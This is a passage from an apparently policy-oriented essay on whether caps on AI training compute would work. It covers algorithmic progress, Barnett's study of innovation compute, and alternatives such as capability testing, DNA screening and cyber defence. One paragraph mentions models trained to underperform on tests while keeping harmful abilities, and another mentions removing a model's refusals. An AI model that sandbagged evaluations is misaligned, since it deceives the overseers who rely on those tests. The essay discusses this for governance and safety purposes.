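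Puri's conclusion that all five workloads need more compute than any of the campaigns seems too strong, because the estimate for a day of transcribing calls at a call centre is at most 10^14 FLOP, well below the figure for the posts. The comparison also mostly concerns running models, which a training threshold does not restrict. But the broader point holds for the larger workloads and also applies to fine-tuning. A limit low enough to cover someone removing a model's refusals would also cover almost everyone who adapts a model for a business or a research project.

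### Would a fixed cap hold?

A cap on training compute would erode more slowly if better methods save the most compute only in large runs. Forethought makes this argument about the 10^24 FLOP limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, who assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Partly for that reason, they would also restrict AI research. If much of that fall came from methods that work best at scale, a cap would keep developers from getting the full benefit, and there would be less need to control research.

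Under the earlier rough projection, a run at the cap would still get part of the gain that larger runs could get, so this would delay the erosion but not stop it. The projection also leaves out better data and RL, which may have produced most of the recent gains.

A cap might also slow research by limiting experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimated the compute used for each one's original experiments, then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under different caps. Limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some had to be tested on many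 chips.

The Transformer, the most telling case, accounts for much of the scale-dependent gain behind Forethought's argument. Yet all the experiments in the paper that introduced it took only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. No proposed cap would have prevented its discovery, but a cap could still have limited its value, because the Transformer's advantage over older networks grows with the size of the training run.

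Barnett's figures probably understate how much compute the research used. They leave out unpublished failed experiments and much of the later work needed to show that a method still helps in large models, and they cover only pre-training. The compute behind new methods has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 10^24 FLOP. A strict cap would then have more effect than it would have had in the past.

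Barnett expects that scarce compute would also push researchers towards methods that take little compute to develop and work well in small models. Those methods would be the most useful to a distributed group training below the cap.

### Measures that do not depend on the size of a run

Testing what a model can do is the most direct alternative. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather set limits by capability, but that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Their agreement therefore uses compute to determine which runs inspectors monitor, and lets inspectors pause a run if the partly trained model shows worrying abilities.

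Below the thresholds, testing mostly depends on the developer's cooperation, as it did with Kimi K3. Puri warns that tests quickly become outdated and that a dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on them while keeping its harmful abilities. When a network publishes its weights, anyone can test the model and try to undo that training. By then it is too late to prevent the release, but defenders can still learn what harmful abilities the model has.

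Governments could also make the publication of weights depend on such tests, whatever the model's size. A useful rule would require developers to test a model by removing its refusals and trying to train it for harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This would address fine-tuning that uses too little compute to reach the thresholds, because the most dangerous models would not be published for others to fine-tune. The rule would not affect models already published, and it would need the cooperation of China, where most of the best open models come from. It would also take strong models away from defenders such as Hugging Face.

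Governments can control a later step in making biological weapons. Someone with a design for a virus still needs materials and a laboratory, as Puri points out, so checks on DNA orders can work regardless of which model produced the design. Work by Wittmann and colleagues suggests that updates can keep these checks useful against AI-designed toxins. Screening only helps if DNA sellers use it, and requiring them to would burden far fewer people than a compute threshold low enough to cover biological models.

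Hackers don't have to buy anything unusual, so stopping them depends more on the targets' own security. Good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks that the NCSC described, but Puri doubts that companies will do enough on their own, because many lack the money and staff. Many of the volunteers who maintain open-source software lack them too. Paying for more repairs to the backlog of flaws that Project Glasswing found would help defend against attackers, whichever model they use.
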